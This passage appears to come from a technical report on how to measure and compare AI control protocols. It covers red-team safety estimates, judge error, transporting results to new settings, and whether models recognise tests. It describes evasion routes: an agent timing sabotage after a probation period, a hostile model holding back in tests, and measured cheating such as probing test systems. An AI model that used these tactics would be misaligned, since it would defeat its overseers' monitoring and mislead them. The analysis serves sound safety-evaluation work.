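Repeated tasks cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the 300 runs use 30 tasks, ten times each, and the correlation between outcomes on the same task is 0.1. The same formula that converts correlated votes into independent ones divides the number of runs by $1+9\times0.1$. This leaves the equivalent of 158 independent runs and raises the upper bound from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent. If the task completely determined the outcome, the 300 runs would be equivalent to only 30, and the bound would be 9.5 percent.

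A safety estimate must account for both sampling error and search error. If the runs put an upper bound of $u$ on the success rate of the best attack found, and the red team found at least a share $\eta$ of the achievable harm, the true rate of harm is at most $u/\eta$. If 300 runs produce no successful attack and the search finds at least half the harm, the safety value is at least about 0.98. If the search may have found only a tenth of the harm, that lower bound drops to about 0.90. More runs reduce $u$, but only evidence about the search, such as whether the red team finds planted flaws, can justify a higher $\eta$.

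This also means that a laboratory comparing two protocols should put its extra effort into attacking the one that looks safer. In this example, the measured harm is 15 percent for protocol A and 10 percent for protocol B. A's true harm is at least 15 percent, because an attack that works proves that harm is possible, so a more thorough attack on A could only strengthen the case for B. B is certainly safer if its red team found more than two thirds of the achievable harm, but here the red team had missed half of it.

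## What existing experiments assume, and when their numbers can be compared

Experiments on AI control vary widely in scale. The smallest use single coding problems, in which the untrusted model writes a short program and researchers check whether the protocol stops faulty programs. Others use longer agent tasks, in which the model has tools and takes many steps, so it can do harm during the work as well as in the finished product. Audits, which are among the lines of work covered in Arb Research's 2025 review of technical AI safety, examine a whole model for dangerous abilities or hidden goals.

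A whole-model audit has little in common with the auditing protocols except the name. It may show how likely the model is to be hostile and what it could do if it were, which helps define red's options in the game, but it doesn't give any protocol a safety value.

### Eight choices that every experiment makes

A control experiment has to settle eight points, explicitly or implicitly. The effects in the table are for a fixed protocol and a red team that plays its best response.

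| What the experiment fixes | Term of the game | Effect on the measured result |
|---|---|---|
| What the red team knows | Red's observations $O_R$, and whether red sees $\pi$ before choosing $\rho$ | More knowledge lowers safety or leaves it unchanged |
| Whether it has memory across tasks | $O_R$, carried from one round to the next | Memory lowers safety or leaves it unchanged |
| Whether one act suffices for serious harm | The harm score $h$ | Safety is lower if one act is enough |
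| Who is trusted | Whether a model's behaviour counts as chance ($P$) or as red's choice ($A_R$) | Trusting more models raises safety |
| Whether auditors are real or simulated, and how reliable | Blue's observations $O_B$ | Perfect simulated auditors raise safety, and also usefulness if real ones would reject some honest work |
| The inspection budget | The inspections left in the starting state | A larger budget raises safety if the company spends it well |
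| How usefulness is scored | The work score $u$ | Ignoring delay, computing costs and quality raises usefulness and leaves safety unchanged |
| Which models play | Red's feasible actions, the trusted model's part of $P$, and honest behaviour $\rho_0$ | A more capable untrusted model lowers safety; a more capable trusted model usually raises it |

The effect of an agent's memory is easy to underestimate. Suppose the company reads the coding agent's first 20 changes as a probation period, accepts the other 980 unread, and shuts the agent down if people find sabotage. An agent that remembers its earlier tasks waits until change 21 and always succeeds, so the safety value is 0. An agent without memory can't tell which change it is on, so it has to sabotage each one with the same probability. Its best choice is about 0.4 percent. It then has a 92 percent chance of getting through the probation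 period and, if it does, a 98 percent chance of sabotaging at least one later change. It succeeds in about 90 percent of deployments, for a safety value of 0.10. A laboratory that reset its model before each task would therefore give a score of 0.10 to a protocol that provides no safety against an agent that remembers its earlier tasks.

Simulated auditors can raise the result much more. Researchers who know where the sabotage is can simulate an auditor by looking up the answer, so the simulated auditor never makes a mistake. If real auditors recognise only 70 percent of the sabotage they read, sending them the monitor's 20 alarms stops 42 percent of attacks instead of 60 percent.

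Results from different setups can sometimes be compared if we know whether each difference raises or lowers the safety score. Suppose one laboratory gives its red team full knowledge of the protocol and memory across tasks, and measures a safety value of 0.85. Another tests a different protocol with a red team that has neither, and measures 0.80. If everything else is the same and both red teams found their best attacks, the first protocol is safer in both setups, because it would score at least 0.85 against the weaker red team and the second would score at most 0.80 against the stronger one. If the scores were swapped, the results would not show which protocol is safer. The same is true if one red team had only memory and the other had only knowledge of the protocol.

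### Whether two numbers estimate the same thing

Few pairs of experiments match this closely. For the rest, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a test with two conditions. The paper develops the test for jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse), but most of the reasoning applies to any attack success rate.

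The quantity that a success rate is meant to estimate is its *estimand*. Comparing two success rates requires that their estimands be comparable and that each rate be a valid measurement of its estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition "conceptual coherence" and illustrate it with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part. Larger samples reduce sampling error but can't fix a comparison of two different quantities.

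For jailbreaks, the estimand depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. It also depends on how the researchers combine several tries at the same request. One published comparison reported success rates of 89 percent for a new method and 31 percent for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the researchers collected 392 responses to each request for the new method and counted a success if the most promising one qualified. For the established method, they judged a single response. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

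$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

A method that almost never works can therefore get a nearly perfect score if the attacker has enough tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the extra tries mattered. Across most settings of the model they tested, a single try succeeded about 20 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries varied a great deal. The single-try average doesn't show how success is spread over the requests. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the others never do, ten tries give the same 20 percent as one, but if every request succeeds a fifth of the time, ten tries give 89 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated requests 50 times each, without any special method, and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 specialised methods on the same model, though with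 a different judge of success.

In the control game, unlike in these jailbreak tests, a failed attempt can prevent the attacker from trying again. Suppose each attempt at sabotage has a 1 percent chance of success. If the company catches every failure and shuts the agent down, the agent gets only one attempt and the safety value is 0.99. If failures go unnoticed and the agent has 392 opportunities, the safety value is 0.02. If 5 percent of attempts lead to a shutdown and the other failures go unnoticed, an agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability $0.01/(0.01+0.05)$, or 17 percent, and the safety value is 0.83. Readers can therefore calculate a safety value from a success rate per attempt only if the report also states what happens after a failure and how many opportunities the agent has.

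Papers also differ in whether the attacker must use one attack for every request or may choose a different one for each. Suppose one kind of sabotage succeeds 90 percent of the time in backup scripts and 10 percent of the time in login code, and another kind does the reverse. With equal numbers of both tasks, either kind alone succeeds half the time, but an agent that picks the right kind for each task succeeds 90 percent of the time. In the control game, red sees the task before it writes, so 90 percent is the relevant figure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that different papers use the label "Top-1" for both ways of counting, so readers have to check how each paper calculated its figure.

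### Whether the measurements are valid

Even when two experiments aim to estimate the same quantity, their test tasks may not represent it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests. Models had answered 31 to 52 percent of them without any jailbreak, and many of the requests were harmless. Among the ten requests about political activities, complying would clearly have violated the policy being tested in one case, been borderline in seven, and been plainly acceptable in two. A control experiment would make the same kind of mistake if it counted a planted fault as serious harm when the fault could not have hurt anyone.

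The other weak point is the *judge*, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge recognises a share $d$ of real successes, and it wrongly reports success for a share $f$ of failures, the expected measured rate is

$$d\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to compare two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each system, but the kinds of mistakes it makes differ between them. The values of $d$ and $f$ below follow from their numbers.

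| | Real successes recognised ($d$) | Failures reported as successes ($f$) | Judge's accuracy | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable although the two systems are equally safe. Using the same judge for both doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that its overall accuracy is the same on both. The choice of judge can even reverse which system looks more vulnerable. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the success rate of one attack at 24 percent on one Claude model and 40 percent on another, while a language-model judge put the rates at 64 and 36 percent.

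Such differences seem common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language models as judges and found that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models' outputs. Their accuracy also varied with the attack and the topic.

If $d$ and $f$ are known, a correction from epidemiology, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, recovers the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the formula above for $\alpha$:

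$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured rate}-f}{d-f}.$$

For both systems this gives 50 percent. But the laboratory has to estimate $d$ and $f$ separately for each system. If it estimated them on system A and used them for both, it would change system B's 60 percent to 73 percent, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that this error grows in proportion to $1/(d-f)$, so using one system's estimates for both is riskiest when the judge is poor.

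When the judge wrongly reports that attacks succeeded, it distorts the results most for good protocols. With the judge's error rates for system A, protocols that let through 1 percent and 5 percent of attacks would have measured rates of 17 percent and 19 percent, which would almost hide a fivefold difference in harm.

In a control experiment, the red team can tell the laboratory which changes it sabotaged, but someone still has to determine whether the sabotage works, especially after a trusted editor has rewritten it. A laboratory may use the same trusted model for this that it uses as the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 60 percent of sabotage. As a judge, the same model recognises everything it catches as a monitor and half of the rest, or 80 percent overall. The protocol then lets through 40 percent of the sabotage, but the judge detects only 20 percent. Correcting for the judge's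 overall rate of 80 percent raises this only to 25 percent, because the judge is worst at recognising the sabotage that gets past the monitor. The judge would understate what random inspection misses by much less, since what random inspection lets through is a fair sample of all sabotage. Running the code and observing what it does is a better test than using the monitor's model as the judge. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI systems in their safety evaluations, so this problem is likely to become more common.

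### What pass and fail leave out

Suppose a red team runs an attack in 100 deployments and harm occurs in 10, which suggests a safety value of 0.90. Some of the other 90 runs may have ended safely because a tool broke, the task was impossible, or the model playing the red team refused to write sabotage, rather than because the protocol worked. If such problems ruled out harm in 50 of the runs, the attack succeeded in 10 of the remaining 50, and the estimate drops to 0.80.

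Only records of the individual runs can distinguish these cases. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should study an agent's instructions, actions and tool results as well as its final score. It gives examples of scores that were too high because agents found the answers online, and scores that were too low because tools were missing or the scoring code had errors.

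Their case study is a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. The usual score is the share of tasks an agent completes in all five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones, and then had language models read the logs without seeing the recorded result. The researchers checked each case by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving out these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

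Flawed tasks affect the two scores in the control game differently. A task that nobody can complete adds nothing to the work done with or without the protocol, so usefulness, the ratio of the two, stays the same. A task in which no sabotage can succeed makes any protocol look safer. Two laboratories with different shares of such tasks would therefore get different safety values for the same protocol, and the problem would not show up in their usefulness scores.

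In the logs, agents with similar scores could also behave very differently. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A benchmark that records only completed work misses most of what the harm score $h$ is meant to measure.

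Test results can also mislead about usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject half of the AI solutions that pass a popular coding benchmark. This distorts usefulness only if they reject edited and unedited solutions at different rates. Suppose they would accept 50 percent of the passing solutions that the untrusted model wrote but only 40 percent of those that a trusted editor had rewritten. A usefulness of 0.80, measured by passed tests, would then be 0.64 if measured by what maintainers accept.

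One objection is that agents' logs can be so long that language models usually have to read them, and these models make mistakes like any other judge. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task, and they recommend having people check a sample of the results. This reply is reasonable for broken tools and ambiguous instructions, which nobody is trying to hide, but weaker for sabotage, where a reader may miss whatever the monitor missed. The laboratory should also decide which runs to exclude before it knows how they ended, because otherwise it could discard runs whose results it dislikes.

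### What a report must state

An experiment in the control game estimates the probability that no serious harm occurs when a particular red strategy plays against a particular protocol. Two such probabilities are comparable if the games differ only in the protocol. The measurements are valid if the test tasks, simulated inspectors and judge accurately represent the real ones. Comparing safety values also requires that the red teams came equally close to their best responses.

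The laboratories' numbers can be comparable even if their procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where a test needs a single definition but different methods for English and French. A laboratory might likewise use different checks for sabotage in database code and in web pages. Even with identical procedures, the numbers aren't comparable if the judge errs more often on one protocol's outputs.

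To place a result in the game, a reader needs the following information:

- the complete protocol, including what happens after an alarm and after the company discovers sabotage;
- the tasks, how the laboratory chose them, and how many make up one deployment;
- the definition of serious harm, with an example, and the number of harmful acts it takes;
- what the red team knew about the protocol, and what it could remember or observe between tasks;
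- the exact versions of the untrusted and trusted models, with their tools, instructions and any safeguards that were active;
- the red team's members, time and number of attempts, and how it chose its final attack;
- the number of inspections, whether people or a simulation did them, and how often they missed sabotage or rejected honest work;
- the judge's two error rates, measured separately for each protocol;
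- the number of independent deployments and the number with serious harm, not only a percentage;
- the honest model's work with and without the protocol, with the added delay, computing and staff time.

Bengio and colleagues report that the red team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what the red team finds.

Several of these items have counterparts in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society while developing it. Another item on the checklist is for developers to state in advance what result would change their conclusion. In a control report, the company could give the success rate at which it would stop using the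 protocol.

Published AI evaluations rarely include this much. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5 percent in about half of cases. Most benchmarks are much simpler to describe than a control experiment, which also has an opponent, a second model and a team of inspectors.

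Details missing from an experiment's logs are hard to restore later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to recalculate the published rates. If a laboratory keeps the result of every attempt, others can work out the chance of success in one try, in 50 tries or before the first discovery, which they usually can't do from a single percentage.

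A laboratory may have good reasons not to publish its most successful attacks, because they could help an attacker or end up in a future model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the report. For a control experiment, that body could confirm the red team's effort and the judge's error rates, and the laboratory could publish everything else.

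## Which results carry over to another model, task or deployment

A company that reads a report on a control protocol usually wants to use the protocol under different conditions. Its untrusted model may be newer than the one in the experiment, its tasks may differ, and its outputs go to real customers. Any of these differences can make a correctly measured safety value wrong for the company. The company can correct for some of them with a short calculation, but others require a new experiment.

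### Recomputing a result from its parts

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a calculation is legitimate. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how well the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. They can't repeat the trial in New York, but they know the ages of its residents. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the researchers can take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

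$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The notation $do(x)$ means that researchers assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it. A result is *transportable* if researchers can compute it for a new place from experiments in the old place and observations in both.

The right formula depends on why the two places differ. Suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and that skills matter only as a sign of age. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If ages are the same in both cities but New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the result applies unchanged, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so researchers have to say which mechanisms they believe differ.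 Any mechanism they don't list is assumed to be the same in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that their colleagues prefer to discuss threats publicly and keep such assumptions to themselves.

The formula works well for a protocol's usefulness. Suppose a trusted editor preserves 90 percent of the honest work in scripts and 60 percent in database code. A laboratory whose tasks are 80 percent scripts and 20 percent database code measures a usefulness of 0.84. A company whose tasks are only 30 percent scripts should expect $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6$, or 0.69. But suppose the laboratory had instead sorted its changes by length, and the company's changes are longer. The company should adjust the figure if its changes are longer because the work is harder, but 0.84 may still be right if they are longer only because its style guide demands more comments.

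Safety needs a different calculation, because red chooses its attack and will choose again in the new setting. Take a monitor whose alarms all go to human inspectors, and two attacks:

| | Sets off an alarm | Inspectors recognise it | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Attack 2 | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Red uses attack 1, so the safety value is 0.40. Suppose a company has inspectors who always recognise attack 1 but are no better at attack 2. Attack 1 now fails 50 percent of the time and attack 2 still fails 45 percent of the time, so red switches to attack 2 and the safety value is 0.45. If the laboratory had published only its figures for attack 1, the company would have calculated a safety value of 0.50. A laboratory that wants others to reuse its results should therefore also publish the attacks that did less well and how each part of the protocol handled them.

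Pearl and Bareinboim prove that a result is transportable if researchers can rewrite it so that they can learn everything that differs in the new setting by observation alone. A company can learn its mix of tasks, its number of inspections and its monitor's false-alarm rate by watching ordinary work. But it can't use observation to learn what a hostile model would write, because it may never see an attack or may not recognise one. Replacing the untrusted model changes those attacks, which only a red team can measure.

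| What is new | What the company has to find out | What must stay unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tasks | Its share of each kind of task | How much work the protocol preserves in each kind |
| Inspection budget | Its numbers of inspections and changes | Alarm rates for each attack, and the inspectors' accuracy |
| Inspectors | How often they recognise each attack, using planted examples | Alarm rates, and the attacks red can carry out |
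| Trusted model | How it handles each known attack | Red's options, with no new attack aimed at the new model's blind spots |
| Untrusted model | Its best attacks and its honest work, using a new red team | The trusted model, the inspectors and the rules of the protocol |

Every row also assumes the same definition of serious harm, the same response to a discovered attack, and a red team with the same knowledge and memory. The condition for a new trusted model is the least plausible, because the old red team had no reason to look for attacks that the new model would miss.

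The parts may also affect one another. Suppose the company moves its alarm threshold so that people receive 100 alarms per 1,000 changes instead of 20, which raises the monitor's detection rate from 60 to 85 percent. If the same people hurry to read all 100 and their accuracy drops from 80 to 50 percent as a result, the protocol stops 42.5 percent of attacks instead of 48. A calculation that accounted for the higher number of alarms but kept the old accuracy would have predicted 68 percent.

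### Another model

Models behave very differently on the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker scores 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

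Knowing who developed a model narrows the range of scores only a little. Two of Google's later models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, came out in the same month and scored 18.6 and 8.0 percent. Using one model's score for another could be wrong by a factor of more than two between these models, and by a factor of nearly 80 across the whole list.

Cheating rates can seem to vary much less when fewer models are compared. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In its hacking tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of 475 runs each, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). A reader who saw only that result might conclude that cheating rates vary by less than a factor of two. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers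 train a model, as well as on its capability. If so, nobody can predict the rate from a capability score alone.

These figures show how often a model misbehaves when nobody has told it to. They are not safety values, because the control game assumes a model that attacks whenever attacking helps it. But a protocol's safety value depends on the untrusted model in other ways, and small differences can matter a great deal. If a protocol accepts a change only when five samples agree, a model that can repeat its sabotage 99 percent of the time instead of 90 percent lowers the safety value from 0.41 to 0.05. The company would have to measure this consistency again for every new model, preferably with a red team that has trained the model to be as consistent as possible.

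A new untrusted model affects usefulness too. If its code is harder to follow, so that a trusted editor understands each part with probability 0.95 instead of 0.99, the share of ten-part changes that survive editing drops from 90 to 60 percent. The drop comes from the wider gap between the untrusted model and the editor, but the company could mistake it for a sign that one of them is worse.

### Another task environment

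Results can also change a lot when the same model is used in different surroundings. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs with ordinary instructions, and in 8.5 percent with explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure. Four of the models, however, cheated more under the stricter instructions. The kind of cheating also changed, from looking up solutions online to probing the test system itself, so a monitor tuned to catch web searches would have become much less useful.

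Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful runs. Earlier audits of similar exercises had suggested that cheating was negligible, and Kouremetis cites two of them, in which NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs and another group found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The environments, models and detection methods all differed, so we can't say how much each contributed to the gap. NIST warns that its figures show only what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

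*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested a small public model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on harmful requests from a standard collection, changing only the language. In English, the model gave no unsafe responses to 75 requests. After machine translation into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 requests, or 9.3 percent. By the usual calculation, the English result gives an upper bound of about 4 percent on the rate of unsafe responses, which was sound for English but did not hold for the other languages.

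The evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. A small AI model judged the responses, and it may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. No Yoruba speaker checked the six responses behind the highest Yoruba rate. Gaikwad presents the experiment as proof that a gap exists, not as a measurement of its size, which seems right.

Gaikwad compares this with the early history of bank security. For about two decades, cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. A 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines then found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures. The mathematics was sound, but thieves had no reason to attack it. Control experiments have the same problem when the deployment environment gives red options that the tests did not. For example, if the tests ran without internet access but the company's agents can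 install outside software packages, the tested attacks will not include one hidden in a package, and reweighting them cannot correct for the omission.

### From test to deployment

Even with the same model and the same tasks, a model may act differently in a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the *evaluation differential* for a given behaviour as

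$$\mathrm{ED}=P_T-P_D,$$

where $P_T$ is the average rate of the behaviour in test-like contexts and $P_D$ is its rate in deployment-like contexts, on the same tasks. A context includes the instructions, the tools and the format of the request. The scorer must give the same response the same mark in both kinds of context, or else the difference may come from the scorer.

The definition doesn't assume anything about what the model knows. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention tests in which models' scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) differed by 24 points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. If testers mostly ask questions and customers mostly don't, this difference in phrasing is enough to produce a differential.

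An average score can't reveal the evaluation differential, because models with the same score can have different differentials. Suppose an evaluation draws half its contexts from test-like ones and half from deployment-like ones, and reports the overall rate of good behaviour. One model behaves well in every test-like context and in no deployment-like context. Another behaves well half the time in both. Both models score one half, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. No calculation from the score alone can tell them apart, and more runs would only make the average more precise. An ordinary benchmark is even less informative about the differential, because it contains only test-like contexts and so provides no direct evidence about $P_D$.

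Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of the consequences. A test finds that a model schemes in 5 percent of cases, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10 percent. Other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 points, so ED is $-0.20$ and

$$P_D=P_T-\mathrm{ED}=0.05+0.20=0.25.$$

The model passed its test easily but far exceeds the limit in use. The claim fails if the rate in use is more than 5 points higher than the rate in testing, so a developer making it needs evidence about the size of that gap as well as a low test score.

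Different claims suffer to different degrees:

| Claim based on a test | What remains if behaviour differs in use |
|---|---|
| The model can do this | The claim stands for the test's conditions |
| The model does this at most so often | The claim stands if the test makes the behaviour more likely than ordinary use does |
| The model does this so often | At best a range, or a bound if the direction of the difference is known |
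| The rate is below a safety limit | Possibly the opposite of the truth, as in the example |

Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the claim as undetermined when nobody can construct a believable deployment context, perhaps because the task exists only as a test.

The rate of harm measured in a control experiment should be an upper bound on the rate in deployment, because the red team attacks in every run, which makes harm more likely than in ordinary use. This holds only if the red team attacks at least as well as the deployed model could. Laboratories often have the untrusted model play the red team, and a hostile model might recognise the experiment and hold back. If its best attack succeeds 20 percent of the time but it uses one that succeeds 5 percent of the time, the laboratory will report a safety value of 0.95 instead of 0.80.

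Human inspectors can also perform better in an evaluation than in deployment. If they know that someone has planted sabotage in this week's changes, they will probably read more carefully than usual. If they recognise 90 percent of the sabotage during the experiment but only 60 percent afterwards, every protocol that depends on them will catch a third less.

### Whether models recognise tests

The size of the problem depends partly on whether models can tell when they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage. To check how realistic their simulation was, they also tested whether models could distinguish it from logs of real coding sessions by the institute's staff. When the simulation used the same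 ordinary tasks as the logs, the best model was right only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The scenarios that offered a chance of sabotage still looked more like tests than the real logs did, and some models said unprompted that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

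Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion that comes from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, from suspicion that comes from the task. Better engineering can remove the first kind, but not the second if models rarely receive such a task in real work. They argue that this may not matter, since a model that gets the same strange task in deployment should be just as suspicious there. The argument holds if a company often assigns such tasks. It is less reassuring for a model that sees thousands of ordinary sessions before it gets an opportunity to misbehave, because it can use those sessions as evidence that it is in real use.

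Models are much better at recognizing tests when the tests are standard benchmarks. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts was a test. Of these transcripts, 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored the answers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

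These measurements also have problems carrying over. A set of questions that worked well for one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08. The models' ratings of how test-like real conversations were also depended on which AI model had taken part in them. That factor should have had no effect, but it explained 11.25 percent of the variation, enough to change the order of the models. If a laboratory compared its model's score with a published one, the difference could therefore come from the transcripts rather than the models.

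If a model answers honestly, asking it directly gives something close to an upper limit on what it would notice unasked. Li and colleagues say nobody has tested whether models do answer honestly. A hostile model has an obvious reason to say it can't tell.

### Simulating a deployment

A developer can also try to make the test nearly identical to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations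 from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The simulation is a practical example of changing one component, since it replaces only the model and keeps the users' messages the same. It also removes most signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. By that measure and two others, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

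When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. This comparison covers only the kinds of forbidden content for which both methods make predictions. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

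Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and a forecast can score well just by getting that broad order right. Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was no more accurate overall, but it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

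The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had carried out a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, most of the error remained, so the mix of conversations was not the main cause. The simulated tools and software differed from the real ones. Without that mismatch, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the forecast went wrong because the researchers assumed that a mechanism was the same in simulation and deployment when it was not.

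Tools are harder to imitate when agents edit files and send requests over a network. Williams and colleagues had a model simulate the tools' responses to coding agents, then asked another model to pick the real session from each pair. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra information. That rose to 49.5 percent when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, which is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

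Outsiders can use the method, but less accurately. With a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more.

### Rare and deliberate harm

The misbehaviour in that study is frequent and mostly careless, while the control game is about a single deliberate act. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. This would help with accidents, which tend to cluster in recognisable situations, but an attacker can choose a situation that the developer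 thinks is safe.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problems that arise when a model intends to do harm. The simulation uses past conversations, so a model that waits for an event more recent than the logs will never attack during it. The method also generates only one reply to each conversation, but an agent may need many steps to do harm, or two changes made weeks apart. Finally, the older model may never have had the access an attack requires, so its logs would contain no suitable opportunity.

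Replacing part of a conversation may leave other clues that it is a test. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages in real conversations, and the identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Traces of the original model therefore survive the replacement, and a hostile model needs only one reliable clue to tell a simulated deployment from a real one. The result doesn't show that any model behaves differently in simulated deployments.

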